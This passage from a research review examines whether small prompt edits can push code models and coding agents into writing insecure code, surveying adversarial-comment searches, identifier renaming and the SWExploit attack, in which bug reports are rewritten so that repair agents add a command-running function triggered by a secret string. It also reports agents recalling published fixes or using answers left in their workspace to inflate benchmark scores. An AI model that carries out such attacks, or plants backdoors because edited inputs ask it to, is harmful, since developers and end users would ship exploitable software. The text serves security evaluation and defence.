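The researchers tested 16 CWEs with 12 tasks each, in five programming languages. The models included StarCoder-3B, CodeLlama-7B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and GitHub Copilot. The share of vulnerable completions rose by about 50 percentage points, and most models remained nearly as good at writing working code. Developing an attack on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct cost less than $10.

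This is strong evidence that an attacker can choose the type of a small flaw. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from edits that leave the request intact. Jenko and colleagues start some searches from a comment instructing the model to use words from the vulnerable version or avoid words from the secure one. They start others from a claim that the program has already cleaned its input. If the model relies on that claim, leaving out the cleaning is a reasonable response to the edited prompt. The random changes may remove or preserve the meaning of these starting comments, so one would have to read the winning comments to know which ones leave the request intact.

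In the paper's printed example, the model stops using a placeholder in an SQL query and inserts the value directly into the query text. A programmer can usually repair a call like that with fewer than ten tokens. The test format also limits what could go wrong, because the model fills a gap in existing code and can't change the code around it. A test for a broken login system would have to let the model write the login system.

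### HackOde's small targets

The attacker in HackOde has more access to the model and a narrower goal. Zeng and colleagues inserted text as a comment in a correct answer of the kind an assistant might find on Stack Overflow. They used gradients, which indicate how changing each token of the comment would affect the probability of the target code. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so they attacked four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters.

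The search first finds a comment that works with one fixed prompt. Because the attacker can't know how the developer will phrase the question, the search then improves the comment against randomly assembled prompts, three at a time, until the model produces the target flaw for all three.

Across 35 programming problems, the average success rate was 84.29%, and the inserted text averaged 33 tokens in inputs of more than 900. When the researchers tried the successful comments on five new prompts per problem, 38% worked on all five and 84% on at least one. On a real coding assistant, they report an average success rate of 75.92%, counting only comments that had already worked in the main experiment. Out of all 35 problems, the attack succeeded on 23 (66%) with each of the two models they tried there.

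These figures are impressive for an attack on small open models, but they provide very little evidence about large flaws. All the targets were nearly identical to the correct code, like the buffer size with "+ 1". Zeng and colleagues also started the search from random symbols mixed with the text that distinguishes the vulnerable code from the correct code, so the initial comment could already contain the tokens that the model was supposed to add.

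A hint like that fits easily into 33 tokens when the flaw is two tokens long. The invoicing application without sessions is missing 130 tokens of necessary code. A comment listing them all would be about four times as long as HackOde's average, and mentioning the missing code might not make a model leave it out. The assistant would also be given a correct reference answer and would have to depart from it in many places instead of one.

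If an attack has to spell out the difference between the correct program and the vulnerable one, a larger flaw requires a larger edit. An attacker who would accept any application without a login, rather than one exact program, may not need to spell it out. INSEC's fixed comments suggest that aiming for any program with a given kind of flaw can work when the flaw is small. HackOde doesn't test whether this works for large flaws, since all its targets were close to correct code.

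HackOde also tried hiding the attack text in a variable name instead of a comment. On Mistral-7b, this reduced the number of successes from 28 of 35 to four. Štorek and colleagues succeeded about half the time with renaming, but they counted any flaw as a success. The contrast weakly suggests that getting some flaw is much easier than getting a particular one, though the models, tasks and search methods also differ.

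| Search | Permitted edit | Access needed | Reported success | Repair of the printed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 3 to 10 sentences of background | Output probabilities | 40% to 62.5% with ten sentences | Under 10 tokens |
| Jenko and colleagues | One short comment | Queries only | About 50 points more vulnerable code | Under 10 tokens |
| Zeng and colleagues | 33 tokens on average, in a comment | Model weights | 84.29% | 2 tokens |
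| Štorek and colleagues | Renamed identifiers | Queries, ideally with probabilities | 52.26% | 6 to 8 tokens |

None of the flaws printed in these four studies is structural, and none depends on an application's permission rules. The newest models tested are Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, from October 2024, and GPT 4.1, from April 2025, so developers can't use the success rates to predict how a model from late 2026 would respond. Repeating the searches would also cost more on current models that don't offer greedy decoding, because the attacker would need several runs to score each candidate.

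### Altered prompts against hardened models

A model trained or steered to write secure code might resist harmful edits better. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, the January 2026 study by Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, is the main test of this idea. It covers SVEN, which steers a model with a learned prefix; SafeCoder, which trains the model further on secure code; and PromSec, which repeatedly repairs the code and rewrites the prompt to match.

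The researchers had GPT-4o alter each prompt in a few fixed ways and measured the result. They didn't keep the most harmful versions and develop them further, so a search that did this could find more harmful edits than the ones they tested.

The effects were moderate or even favourable when judged by static analysis alone. The share of SafeCoder's programs rated secure fell from 89.0% to 80.6% when the altered comments reversed the security advice, and to between 86% and 87% after the other changes. PromSec's share rose from 88% after every change, reaching as much as 98% when the researchers added dead code (code that never affects what the program does). *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* suggests that messier input triggers more rounds of repair, but also warns that PromSec may have learned to satisfy the analyser.

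The joint scores support that warning. On a second set of Python tasks, the researchers ran tests for both function and security. The table compares the share of programs that the analyser CodeQL rated secure with the share that passed these tests:

| Method | CodeQL, original prompt | Tests, original prompt | CodeQL, reversed advice | Tests, reversed advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 61.0% | 1.3% |
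| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 71.8% | 2.8% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 99.4% | 3.1% |

With the reversed advice, CodeQL passed nearly all of PromSec's programs even though 70.8% of them didn't run. A search guided by CodeQL's results could similarly reward edits that break the program or make CodeQL misclassify it.

In the tests, the rate of secure, working code was only 3% to 13% before anyone altered a prompt, although the abstract says it collapses to between 3% and 17% under attack. SVEN and PromSec did lose more than three-quarters of their few secure, working programs, while SafeCoder hardly changed.

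The upper figure of 17% comes from a "consensus" score that is hard to interpret, so the test results are safer to rely on. The score should count only programs that pass every analyser and the tests, so it shouldn't exceed the share that passes the tests, but it does for all three methods, both before and after the change. For SVEN and SafeCoder, it almost exactly matches the verdicts of GPT-4o, which was one of the judges.

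Reversing the advice also changes the request. If an instruction to validate the input is changed to an instruction to disable validation, a model that leaves out the check has followed the prompt. The losses in the table therefore don't show that a small edit can make hardened models insecure while the request stays the same. The rewrites in a student's informal style are fairer tests, and in the static analysis they had smaller effects on SVEN and SafeCoder.

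As another defence, Štorek and colleagues trained models on examples of successful attacks, but their search still succeeded more than 87% of the time. They tested this on small models that classify code as vulnerable or not, so the result is weak evidence about models that write code.

### When a search finds nothing

If someone attacks a current model and finds no small edit that removes the login from the invoicing application, such an edit could still exist, and a different method or a larger budget might find it.

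The size of the search alone can decide whether an attack succeeds. Wu and colleagues succeeded on 25 tasks with CodeLlama when the search kept 100 versions of the text, but on only 17 when it kept 40. At least eight tasks would have looked safe to someone who ran only the smaller search. The type of edit allowed can matter even more. On Mistral-7b, attacks using an inserted comment succeeded on at least 24 of HackOde's 35 targets where attacks using a variable name failed.

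If none of 5,000 randomly sampled edits is harmful, the share of harmful edits among all possible ones is probably below 0.06%. But if a million renamings are possible, up to 600 could still be harmful, and an attacker needs only one. This calculation doesn't apply to a guided search, because it concentrates on edits similar to those that scored well early on.

The score may also be unsuitable for large flaws. Wu and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both measure the probability of one particular target program, which is a reasonable guide for a function of a few lines. But an application without a login could be written in countless ways. An edit might make such applications much more common while making the chosen one less probable, perhaps because the model is now more likely to use different variable names. The search would then discard the edit that the attacker wanted.

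A failed search for an edit that removes the login is more informative if the same method can find edits that cause a smaller flaw. The experimenter could run the search on the same model and application, with the same budget, but aim for a local flaw such as one missing owner check. If it usually finds edits that cause the local flaw but never finds one that removes the login, the size of the flaw is a plausible reason for the failure. If it finds neither, the model may be robust or the search may be weak.

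To tell these apart, she could train a copy of the model to leave out the login whenever a certain short phrase appears, and then check whether the search finds a phrase that works. If it finds none in the copy, where one certainly exists, then finding none in the original model gives almost no reassurance.

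## Testing whole applications and coding agents

Testing whether a small prompt edit can make a model leave out a login requires a task that includes writing one. Except for CrowdStrike's task of building a website for a Uyghur community, nearly all the tasks so far involved writing one function or a few lines inside existing code.

Such a task has to leave the whole authorization scheme to the model. If existing code already handles sessions, a model that adds one page to the invoicing application can omit the owner condition but not the session handling. Logic flaws need less code, but the task still has to include a rule about who may do what.

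In the BaxBench benchmark, a model writes the complete server side of a web application. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks, and the tests send both ordinary and malicious requests to the running program. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), coding agents added features to existing projects. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, run commands and revise its work over many steps.

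### Insecure code without any edit

SusVibes, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, has 186 tasks covering 79 CWEs. Each comes from a public Python project in which a programmer wrote a feature with a vulnerability and later fixed it. The researchers rolled the project back to before the fix, deleted the feature and had an agent write it again from a description that didn't mention security. They then ran the project's own tests, on average 67 for function and 3.5 for security, to check whether the new code worked and whether it had the old vulnerability.

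Endor Labs, a software security company, publishes similar scores for newer agents. The table combines some results from SusVibes with some from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and Endor Labs' *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, Not Codex*:

| Agent and model | Published by | Works | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | Zhao and colleagues | 57.0% | 11.8% |
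| SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | Zhao and colleagues | 37.1% | 12.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude 4 Sonnet | Zhao and colleagues | 41.4% | 5.9% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | Endor Labs | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | Endor Labs | 62.6% | 22.4% |
| Cursor, Opus 4.7 | Endor Labs | 91.1% | 22.9% |

Comparing the two percentages within a row is safer than comparing rows from different publishers. In every row, the agent writes working code far more often than secure code. With SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% of the working solutions were vulnerable.

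Some of the 2026 scores were also too high at first. Compagna (2026), in *Recall Not Reasoning*, reports that agents had found answers left in their workspace or recalled the project developers' published fix. After Endor Labs corrected for this, the gap between working and secure code remained.

These percentages overstate how often agents write insecure code in general, because Zhao and colleagues chose features that a human programmer had already implemented insecurely. They still limit tests of prompt edits. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working, secure code on about 22 of the 186 tasks, so an edit could introduce a vulnerability in at most those 22.

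The scores also don't separate structural flaws from local ones. The programmers' own security fixes averaged about 30 lines in 1.6 files, and the longest was 263 lines, so some of the original flaws may well have been structural. But an agent can fail the same test with a much smaller mistake. In the example that Zhao and colleagues analyse, an agent rewrote the function that checks passwords in Django. The secure version performs a dummy check when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returns immediately in that case, which lets an attacker use the response time to work out which usernames exist.

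There is very little data on access control, the category closest to logic flaws. Of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions to access control tasks, a third were secure in developer tools and none were secure in data science or AI projects. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, none were secure in developer tools, but half were secure in AI projects. These percentages differ so much that each probably comes from only a handful of tasks.

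*Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) has 26 security tests that the generated code initially failed, including six for access control and two for sessions and configuration. Models evidently make these mistakes without a prompt edit, but the tests were chosen because the code failed them, so we can't use them to estimate how often.

BaxBench seems better suited to finding structural flaws because the model writes the whole server. However, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) points out that each scenario has only one to four security tests and that the whole benchmark covers 13 types of weakness. An application can therefore pass with a serious flaw that its tests aren't designed to exploit. In two scenarios, the security tests end without a result by design, so no application can count as secure.

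We therefore have decent evidence that agents often write vulnerable code for security-sensitive features, but hardly any on how often those flaws are structural.

### How size multiplies the chances

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 200 applications that people had built mainly by describing them to an AI system. More than 90% had at least one vulnerability. This figure doesn't show that the flaws were large, since one small mistake is enough for an application to be counted.

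Suppose an application has 20 endpoints (addresses at which it accepts requests), and the model forgets the permission check on each one 1% of the time, independently of the others. The probability of at least one gap is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

Eighteen percent of the applications are vulnerable, but about nine in ten of those have only one gap, which a programmer could close with a single ownership check. These are therefore mostly local flaws in large programs.

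This makes it hard to test the effects of edits on whole applications. If the model samples its output, two runs of the same unedited prompt will produce one vulnerable application and one that isn't about 30% of the time. If an edit added 0.1 to the log-odds of omitting each check, the share of vulnerable applications would rise only from 18.2% to 19.9%, and nearly all the additional flaws would be local too.

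The pattern of unprotected endpoints is more informative than whether any exist. If a model forgot each check independently, it would almost never leave all 20 endpoints open, so the flaw in an application like CrowdStrike's almost certainly has a common cause, such as a design without sessions. A model that protects every endpoint with one central check can also leave them all open by forgetting that check. That flaw may be local if the sessions and user records exist and only the call to the check is missing.

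### Why agents fail to repair larger flaws

An agent that builds an application may also be its only reviewer, so it matters whether agents can repair flaws of this kind. Luo and colleagues tested repair with SecProbe, their collection of repositories with planted vulnerabilities. The agents were told to look for vulnerabilities but not where they were, and a repair counted only if it blocked every planted flaw without breaking the program.

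The researchers ran nine models, each in two agent programs. GLM-5.3 did best, with complete repairs on 28.33% of the 353 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 26.06%.

These scores are low partly because each task has an average of 3.6 flaws. An agent with a 71% chance of repairing each flaw, independently of the others, would repair all of them in only about 28% of tasks. The agents may therefore be considerably better at repairing a single flaw than these scores suggest.

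Luo and colleagues sorted 253 failed attempts by their main cause, which is exactly the number of tasks that the best configuration failed:

| Main cause of failure | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired some affected functions or paths but not others | 96 | 37.9% |
| Misjudged the cause or location of the flaw | 58 | 22.9% |
| Missed a rule about permissions, permitted values or the order of operations | 52 | 20.6% |
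| Broke something else | 24 | 9.5% |
| Other or unclear | 23 | 9.1% |

In the largest group, as one would expect from structural flaws, an agent protects one operation, but an attacker can reach the same data through another. In the second group, an agent might add checks to a visible operation but leave the unsafe decision in a helper function that the operation calls. The third group resembles logic flaws. A repair can handle each request correctly and still fail over a sequence of requests, because an earlier action changed what the user is allowed to do. An agent's own tests can miss this failure if an unrelated check happens to reject the request.

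Because the flaws were planted, the results don't show how often agents write such flaws themselves. The flaws also weren't all large. Only 34% of the individual vulnerabilities involved more than one file, and Luo and colleagues warn that their file counts are not minimum patch sizes. But the results make it less plausible that an agent would reliably notice and repair a missing authorization scheme in its own work, especially if nobody asked it to look for vulnerabilities.

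### Bug reports that ask for a vulnerability

Attackers can also make repair agents add vulnerabilities. In *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) studied agents that read a bug report on GitHub and write a patch. Their attack, SWExploit, rewrites a genuine report so the agent fixes the bug and also adds a function that runs an attacker's command. The function runs the command only when its input starts with a particular string, such as "abcdefedcba". Ordinary tests don't use that string, so the patch passes them.

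They tried the attack on 300 bugs with 12 combinations of agent and model. Their main measure takes the patches that fixed the bug and passed the tests, and counts how many also contained the dangerous function and called it from somewhere else. They separately tried to exploit the patches with a small set of inputs, which gives a lower bound:

| Agent and model | Bugs fixed | Correct patches with the added flaw | Correct patches exploited |
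|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% | 91% | 73% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 80% | 10% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 78% | 53% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 45% | 87% | 45% |
| ExpeRepair, Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 75% | 42% |

The 91% success rate that Chen and colleagues highlight comes from a weak model that fixed only about 33 bugs, but the rates for stronger models are also high. It is less clear how dangerous each success is. In a Django patch they printed, the agent changed two harmless hint messages in the library itself. The dangerous function appears only in two scripts the agent wrote to reproduce the bug and test its fix, so a visitor to a website built with Django could not reach it.

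The changes to the reports are much larger than a typo. In a printed example, the attacker adds a fake error message, a 37-word requirement, and a script of about 17 lines. The requirement tells the agent to implement a function that "executes commands via subprocess" when the input begins with the secret string, and the script inserts a call to that function. An agent that writes this function has done what the edited report requested, so the edit fails the condition that the vulnerable program must still be a bad answer to the edited report.

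Two further results suggest that the attack depends on what the report requests and very little on its exact wording. When the researchers had a model rephrase the altered reports as a defence, the share of patches with the flaw fell only from 77% to 75% for one model and from 79% to 77% for another. Four different secret strings also gave similar rates, from 79% to 85%. If a typo changed the code only because two outputs were almost equally likely, rephrasing would probably remove much more of its effect.

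Chen and colleagues also measured how similar the altered reports were to the originals, using a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The similarity exceeded 0.93 on a scale where 1 is identical. These edits added a request for a backdoor, so a high score doesn't prove that an edit left the request unchanged.

The added flaw is also small. In the simplest version, replacing `subprocess.run(param)` with `pass`, a change of seven tokens, makes the function harmless. The attack shows that a large agent-written patch can contain a flaw that the project's tests miss, but it provides no evidence that a small edit can cause a structural flaw.

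In an attack called FCV, Peng and colleagues prompt agents to write patches that pass tests but leave a program vulnerable. FCV succeeded on at most 20% of correct patches when Chen and colleagues compared it with their own attack. But their measure put FCV at a disadvantage because FCV doesn't try to make the rest of the program call the vulnerable code.

An attacker isn't necessary, either. Using stricter tests, Shen and colleagues rejected many patches that stopped the original crash. They also looked at 92 tasks in an existing benchmark where the developers had fixed the cause outside the functions listed in the crash report. On these tasks, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped the reported crash by changing a listed function instead.

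### Whether later steps amplify or undo a difference

An agent working on an application may take hundreds of steps (Zhao and colleagues allowed 200). Taking that many steps could make small prompt edits either more or less dangerous, and there are good reasons to expect each.

Agents may amplify the effects of a small prompt edit because they read their own earlier work. Jha and colleagues describe how an agent's context can include the conversation so far, project files, error messages and notes from previous sessions, all of which can affect every later action. A remark in the plan that the application is only a demo therefore has more opportunities to cause multiple vulnerabilities than it would in a single answer.

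A prompt edit could also change many protections at once if it changed which framework an agent chose. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two agents build the same web application with logins, file uploads and administrator controls. The prompts left the security defaults to the agents, and Ong and Vikati ran 33 exploit tests on the finished code from each of 12 sessions. They attribute the headline scores mostly to the frameworks. They repeated each condition three times, which gives some indication of how much results vary when the prompt stays the same, but they did not test an edited prompt for comparison.

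However, an agent usually restates the request in its own words before it starts. A typo may disappear in the restatement and have no further effect unless it changed the plan. The agent can also run its code, read the errors and review the result.

How much this helps depends on what the agent checks. A test that confirms a customer can open her own invoice passes whether or not other customers can open it too, so ordinary functional tests give the agent no reason to add a missing permission check. The agents in SusVibes could run their code and revise it, and most of their working solutions were still vulnerable. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* reports that some of BaxBench's functional tests even use values that break security requirements. An agent that saw secure code fail those tests might remove a good security control.

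Asking an agent to consider security before it writes code seems to help a little. Zhao and colleagues had SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet first pick the relevant weaknesses from a list and then write the code with those risks in mind. The number of working, secure solutions rose from about 22 to 27, but working solutions overall fell from 106 to 93. The agent picked an average of 7.2 weakness types per task and still often missed the right one. Even when the researchers named the right one, the number of secure solutions reached only 28. Single runs could easily differ by five or six tasks by chance alone.

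Reviewing for logic flaws looks harder still. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, the best of six agents found a given logic flaw in 23.11% of attempts, or 26.52% when it could read the source code. Those agents had 20 minutes and had to work out the application's rules, so an agent given the customer's requirements might do considerably better.

Suppose a prompt edit raises the probability that an agent builds an application without sessions from 5% to 15%, and a later review catches 80% of these applications. The final rates are then 1% and 3%. The review reduces the edit's effect from ten percentage points to two, but the edited prompt is still three times as likely to produce the flaw. Detecting the smaller difference with 80% probability would take about 760 runs of each prompt, instead of about 140. The final rates assume that the review catches the same share of flawed applications under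 both prompts. If the edit made the agent treat the project as a demonstration, the same agent might also see nothing wrong with the missing sessions when it reviewed the application.

None of these studies measures amplification or correction by having an agent build the same application many times from both an original prompt and a copy with a small edit, such as a typo. Chen and colleagues describe research on attacks against software engineering agents as scarce. The SusVibes experiment with hints comes fairly close to such a test because it kept the task the same and changed only the guidance, but a hint that names a weakness influences the agent much more directly than a typo does.

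*Discovery or Memorization?* makes another matched comparison, but tests agents on finding flaws instead of writing code that might contain them. The researchers had disguised each application by changing its name, web addresses and other identifying details. When they restored these details for 20 vulnerabilities, the agents' success rate rose from 21.25% to 40.83%. Evidently, details that leave an application's rules unchanged can greatly affect what an agent achieves over many steps. However, the edit changed many details at once, and it helped by letting agents recognise software they had seen in training.

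That kind of recognition could also distort a test of typos. Shen and colleagues found that about 25% of agents' patches on an existing benchmark were extremely similar to the developers' published patches. An agent that remembers the published code may reproduce it despite a typo in the prompt, so it could look more robust on well-known projects than on an application nobody has built before.

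## Scoring the code and ruling out chance

A reported flip can be false in two ways. The security test may have misclassified one of the two programs, or the model could have written the vulnerable program even without the edit.

### What each security test can detect

Static analysers are fast and easy to run, but they match code against fixed patterns and can misjudge it as a result. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a CodeQL rule for detecting programs that check web addresses carelessly. The rule caught two insecure programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one.

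This is a serious problem for studies of flips, because small prompt edits often change a program's style. If the model writes one insecure check before the edit and a slightly different insecure one after it, the analyser may report a flip even though the security hasn't changed.

Analysers can also miss most of the flaws. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on code that GitHub Copilot wrote for SecurityEval, an older benchmark. CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the programs, while human reviewers found it in 73.84%.

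Exploit tests run the program and attack it, so the style of the code matters much less. CWEval's tests check the outcome of each attack. If the weakness lets a hostile input stall the program, the test sets a time limit. For some memory errors in C, the tests use an address sanitizer, which reports invalid memory accesses while the program runs. Peng and colleagues also checked the tests by writing at least one secure and one insecure solution to every task. The insecure solution had to pass the function test and fail the security test, and the secure one had to pass both.

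As with BaxBench, a program can pass CWEval's security test while containing a weakness that the test doesn't attack.

Judge models can assess any code without a separate rule for each flaw. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) compared three methods on 100 Python snippets about file operations. The judge's verdicts were close to those of two human reviewers, while the Python scanner Bandit did much worse. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 cases, but its task was easier because it only had to check whether a reported finding matched the evidence about a known vulnerability.

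| Security test | Local flaws | Structural flaws | Logic flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | Those that match a rule | Rarely, since the secure code is missing altogether | Almost never |
| Exploit test | Those it attacks | Yes, if it tries every page | Yes, if its author encodes the application's rules |
| Judge model | Many | Often, if it reads the whole program | Only if it has the rules |
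| Human reviewer | Most | Most, but slowly | Only with knowledge of the rules |

### Testing who may do what

Tests for logic flaws need at least two users, because the same request can be allowed for one and forbidden for the other. In the Graylog case, the server returned the same success message whether users created tokens for themselves or for an administrator, so a test that checks only this message can't distinguish the two cases.

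*Discovery or Memorization?* therefore checks the effect of a request. Its tests compare the stored data before and after the attack, check the response for protected content, or detect an external event that the attack should trigger. The researchers also ran a known attack on a vulnerable and a patched version of each application, and required the test to flag only the vulnerable one. They reviewed every run in their experiments and found no wrong verdicts.

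For the invoicing application, an experimenter could test four situations with two customers, Anna and Ben:

- Anna creates an invoice containing a unique amount and opens it. This must work.
- Ben requests the same invoice. The amount must not appear anywhere in the response.
- Anna shares the invoice with Ben and then withdraws his access. Ben, still logged in, repeats a request that worked a minute earlier.
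- Ben starts changing a shared draft but sends the change only after Anna has approved the invoice.

The third test catches applications that check permissions only at login. The fourth catches those that check each request separately but ignore what has happened between requests. The experimenter has to specify fixed page addresses and field names in the prompt, or the tests won't run on every version of the application.

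The order of requests can also invalidate a test. In one run in *Discovery or Memorization?*, an agent tested whether one user could delete another's passkey (a credential that replaces a password). It first deleted the passkey from the owner's account. When it then tried as the other user, there was nothing left to delete, so the attempt could not show whether the application would have allowed the deletion. Each test should start from a fresh copy of the data.

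### Code that does nothing

Anna's successful request matters because an application that refuses every request would pass all of Ben's tests. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* reports that 37% to 60% of the outputs counted as secure did not work.

Broken code can also distort comparisons between models. Peng and colleagues tested CodeLlama-7B before and after training with SafeCoder, the method that trains a model further on secure code. The share of programs that worked fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that were both working and secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. But among working programs, the secure share rose slightly, from about 45% to 48%. A reader who saw only the drop from 13.8% to 7.4% could conclude that training made the code less secure, when the drop was mostly due to fewer programs working.

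For a flip to count, both programs must therefore pass the function test.

### When the judge's errors depend on the prompt

CrowdStrike checked its judge model against a human annotator on 85 responses, and the two agreed on 91% of them, which corresponds to eight errors. With so few responses, the true error rate could be from about 4% to 18%.

Errors like these don't necessarily create a false effect. Let $v$ be the true share of vulnerable programs, $R$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $F$ the share of secure programs that it wrongly flags. The rate it reports is

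$$vR + (1-v)F$$

If $R$ and $F$ are the same for both prompts, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by $R - F$. The judge then makes a real effect look smaller but can't create a false one. If $R$ or $F$ changes with the wording of the prompt, the judge can report a difference where none exists.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 programs per prompt. The numbers reproduce the rates that CrowdStrike published for prompts without an added phrase and for the industrial control system in Tibet:

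| | No phrase | With phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable programs | 150 | 150 |
| Vulnerable programs that the judge catches | 135 | 141 |
| Secure programs that the judge wrongly flags | 55 | 131 |
| Reported vulnerability rate | 19.0% | 27.2% |
| Agreement with a perfect reviewer | 93% | 86% |

The code is equally secure in both columns, and the judge is right about 90% of the time on average. CrowdStrike's check could not have ruled out a rise in false alarms like the one in this example. The study used 121 versions of the prompt, but the check covered 85 responses, so most versions had at most one checked response. To detect the rise, a person would have to check about 190 secure programs for each of the two prompts.

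Wording could plausibly affect a judge this much. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same code with different surrounding text. One version stressed that recognising safe code prevents delays, and another that missing a flaw could cause a breach. GPT 5.2's rate of wrongly flagging secure C and C++ code was about 22 percentage points higher with the second version, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was about 19 points higher. Changing the description of the code's author affected detection of flaws that require reasoning about the program about twice as much as detection of flaws with a recognisable pattern, so wording may be a particular problem when judging logic flaws.

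However, their cues were about the review itself, and the code was hard to judge. When they varied the author, only about half of the models' alarms were correct, about the same as guessing on that dataset. An incidental place name might affect a better judge much less. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also cites a benchmark of 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on the strongest models. But *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that minor changes to a judge's prompt systematically skewed its decisions about code.

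The simplest protection is to hide the prompt from the judge. This may not be enough, because the code can repeat the prompt's wording in comments and names, as with CrowdStrike's Uyghur application, which was called "Uyghurs Unchained". The experimenter should remove such traces too. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study in which separating code from its comments protected models better than telling them to distrust the comments.

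She can also measure the judge's bias directly by showing it the same program twice, once with the original prompt and once with the edited one. Since the program is identical, any systematic change in the verdict is the judge's error. McNemar's test, which Shahriar and colleagues used, suits these pairs because it counts only those where the verdict changed. When they described the code's author as a junior developer instead of a senior security engineer, GPT 5.2 stopped detecting 23 vulnerabilities and started detecting five others. If the description had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,100 experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 15 detections and gained 12, so its overall detection rate hardly changed even though 27 verdicts did.

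### Why the same prompt can yield different code

Even if the security test is perfect, the model might have written the vulnerable program without the prompt edit. Greedy decoding doesn't fully rule this out, because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. In BF16, adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1.

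The order of additions depends on the hardware and on how many requests it processes together. A prompt may therefore produce different tokens alone than in a batch with other prompts, even at temperature 0 (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which considers this a primary reason why hosted models seem unpredictable to users. These users usually can't choose whose requests are batched with theirs.

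Rounding changes the output only if the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can change too.

The researchers ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. With BF16, a small reasoning model gave differing answers to over 90% of the problems in a maths benchmark. With 32-bit numbers, this happened for 2.2% of the problems, but using them roughly doubles the memory and time required. But different text often leads to the same verdict. On easy coding problems, the models' accuracy with BF16 had a standard deviation of only 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points across the 12 combinations.

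The verdict varied between identical runs in two of 324 cases, which Sternfeld and colleagues attribute to this kind of rounding. This average rate can be misleading, because the tasks that flip after small edits are likely to be the same ones that vary without any edit. A rounding difference can tip a nearly even choice just as a typo can. An experimenter therefore needs to test null edits on every task where she claims a flip.

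### Null edits and neutral edits

Null edits should run under the same conditions as the real ones. If a researcher runs the original prompts on Monday and the edited ones on Friday, the provider may have changed the hardware, the batch sizes or even the model in between. Mixing original and edited prompts at random in one session is safer.

Null edits can't show which property of an edit caused a flip, so the experimenter needs neutral edits, which change the prompt by the same amount but lack the feature under study. To test whether "based in Tibet" makes code less secure, she could compare it with "based in Nepal" and several other places. To test a typo in "otherwise", she could compare it with typos of the same kind in other words.

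The neutral edit should have the same number of tokens as the edit being tested, because a longer prompt changes the position of everything after the edit and can change the order in which the model adds numbers. Several neutral edits are better than one, because any single edit might be harmful too.

The two controls test different things. Suppose the model writes vulnerable code in 2% of runs with the null edit, and in 6% with either the suspicious phrase or its neutral substitutes. Then small edits do make the code from this prompt less secure, but not because of what the phrase means.

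### How many outputs are enough

When a model samples its output, the experimenter has to compare rates. To detect a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% probability, using the usual 5% significance level, she needs roughly this many independent outputs from each prompt:

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% probability of detection.

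| Vulnerable outputs before the edit | After the edit | Outputs needed per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 50% | about 20 |

All but the last of these rises are doublings, and a doubling is much harder to detect when the flaw is rare. This is a particular problem for structural flaws if models seldom write them without an edit. Twenty runs are enough to confirm a very large effect on one prompt, but detecting a small change in a rare flaw takes so many runs that it is hardly practical for whole applications.

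If 3,000 independent outputs contain no flaw, the limit of about one in a thousand comes from solving this equation for the flaw's rate $p$:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05$$

This limit holds only if the security test catches every flaw. On SecurityEval, CodeQL caught only about a quarter of the flaws that manual review found. If the security test also catches a quarter, the limit rises to 0.4%.

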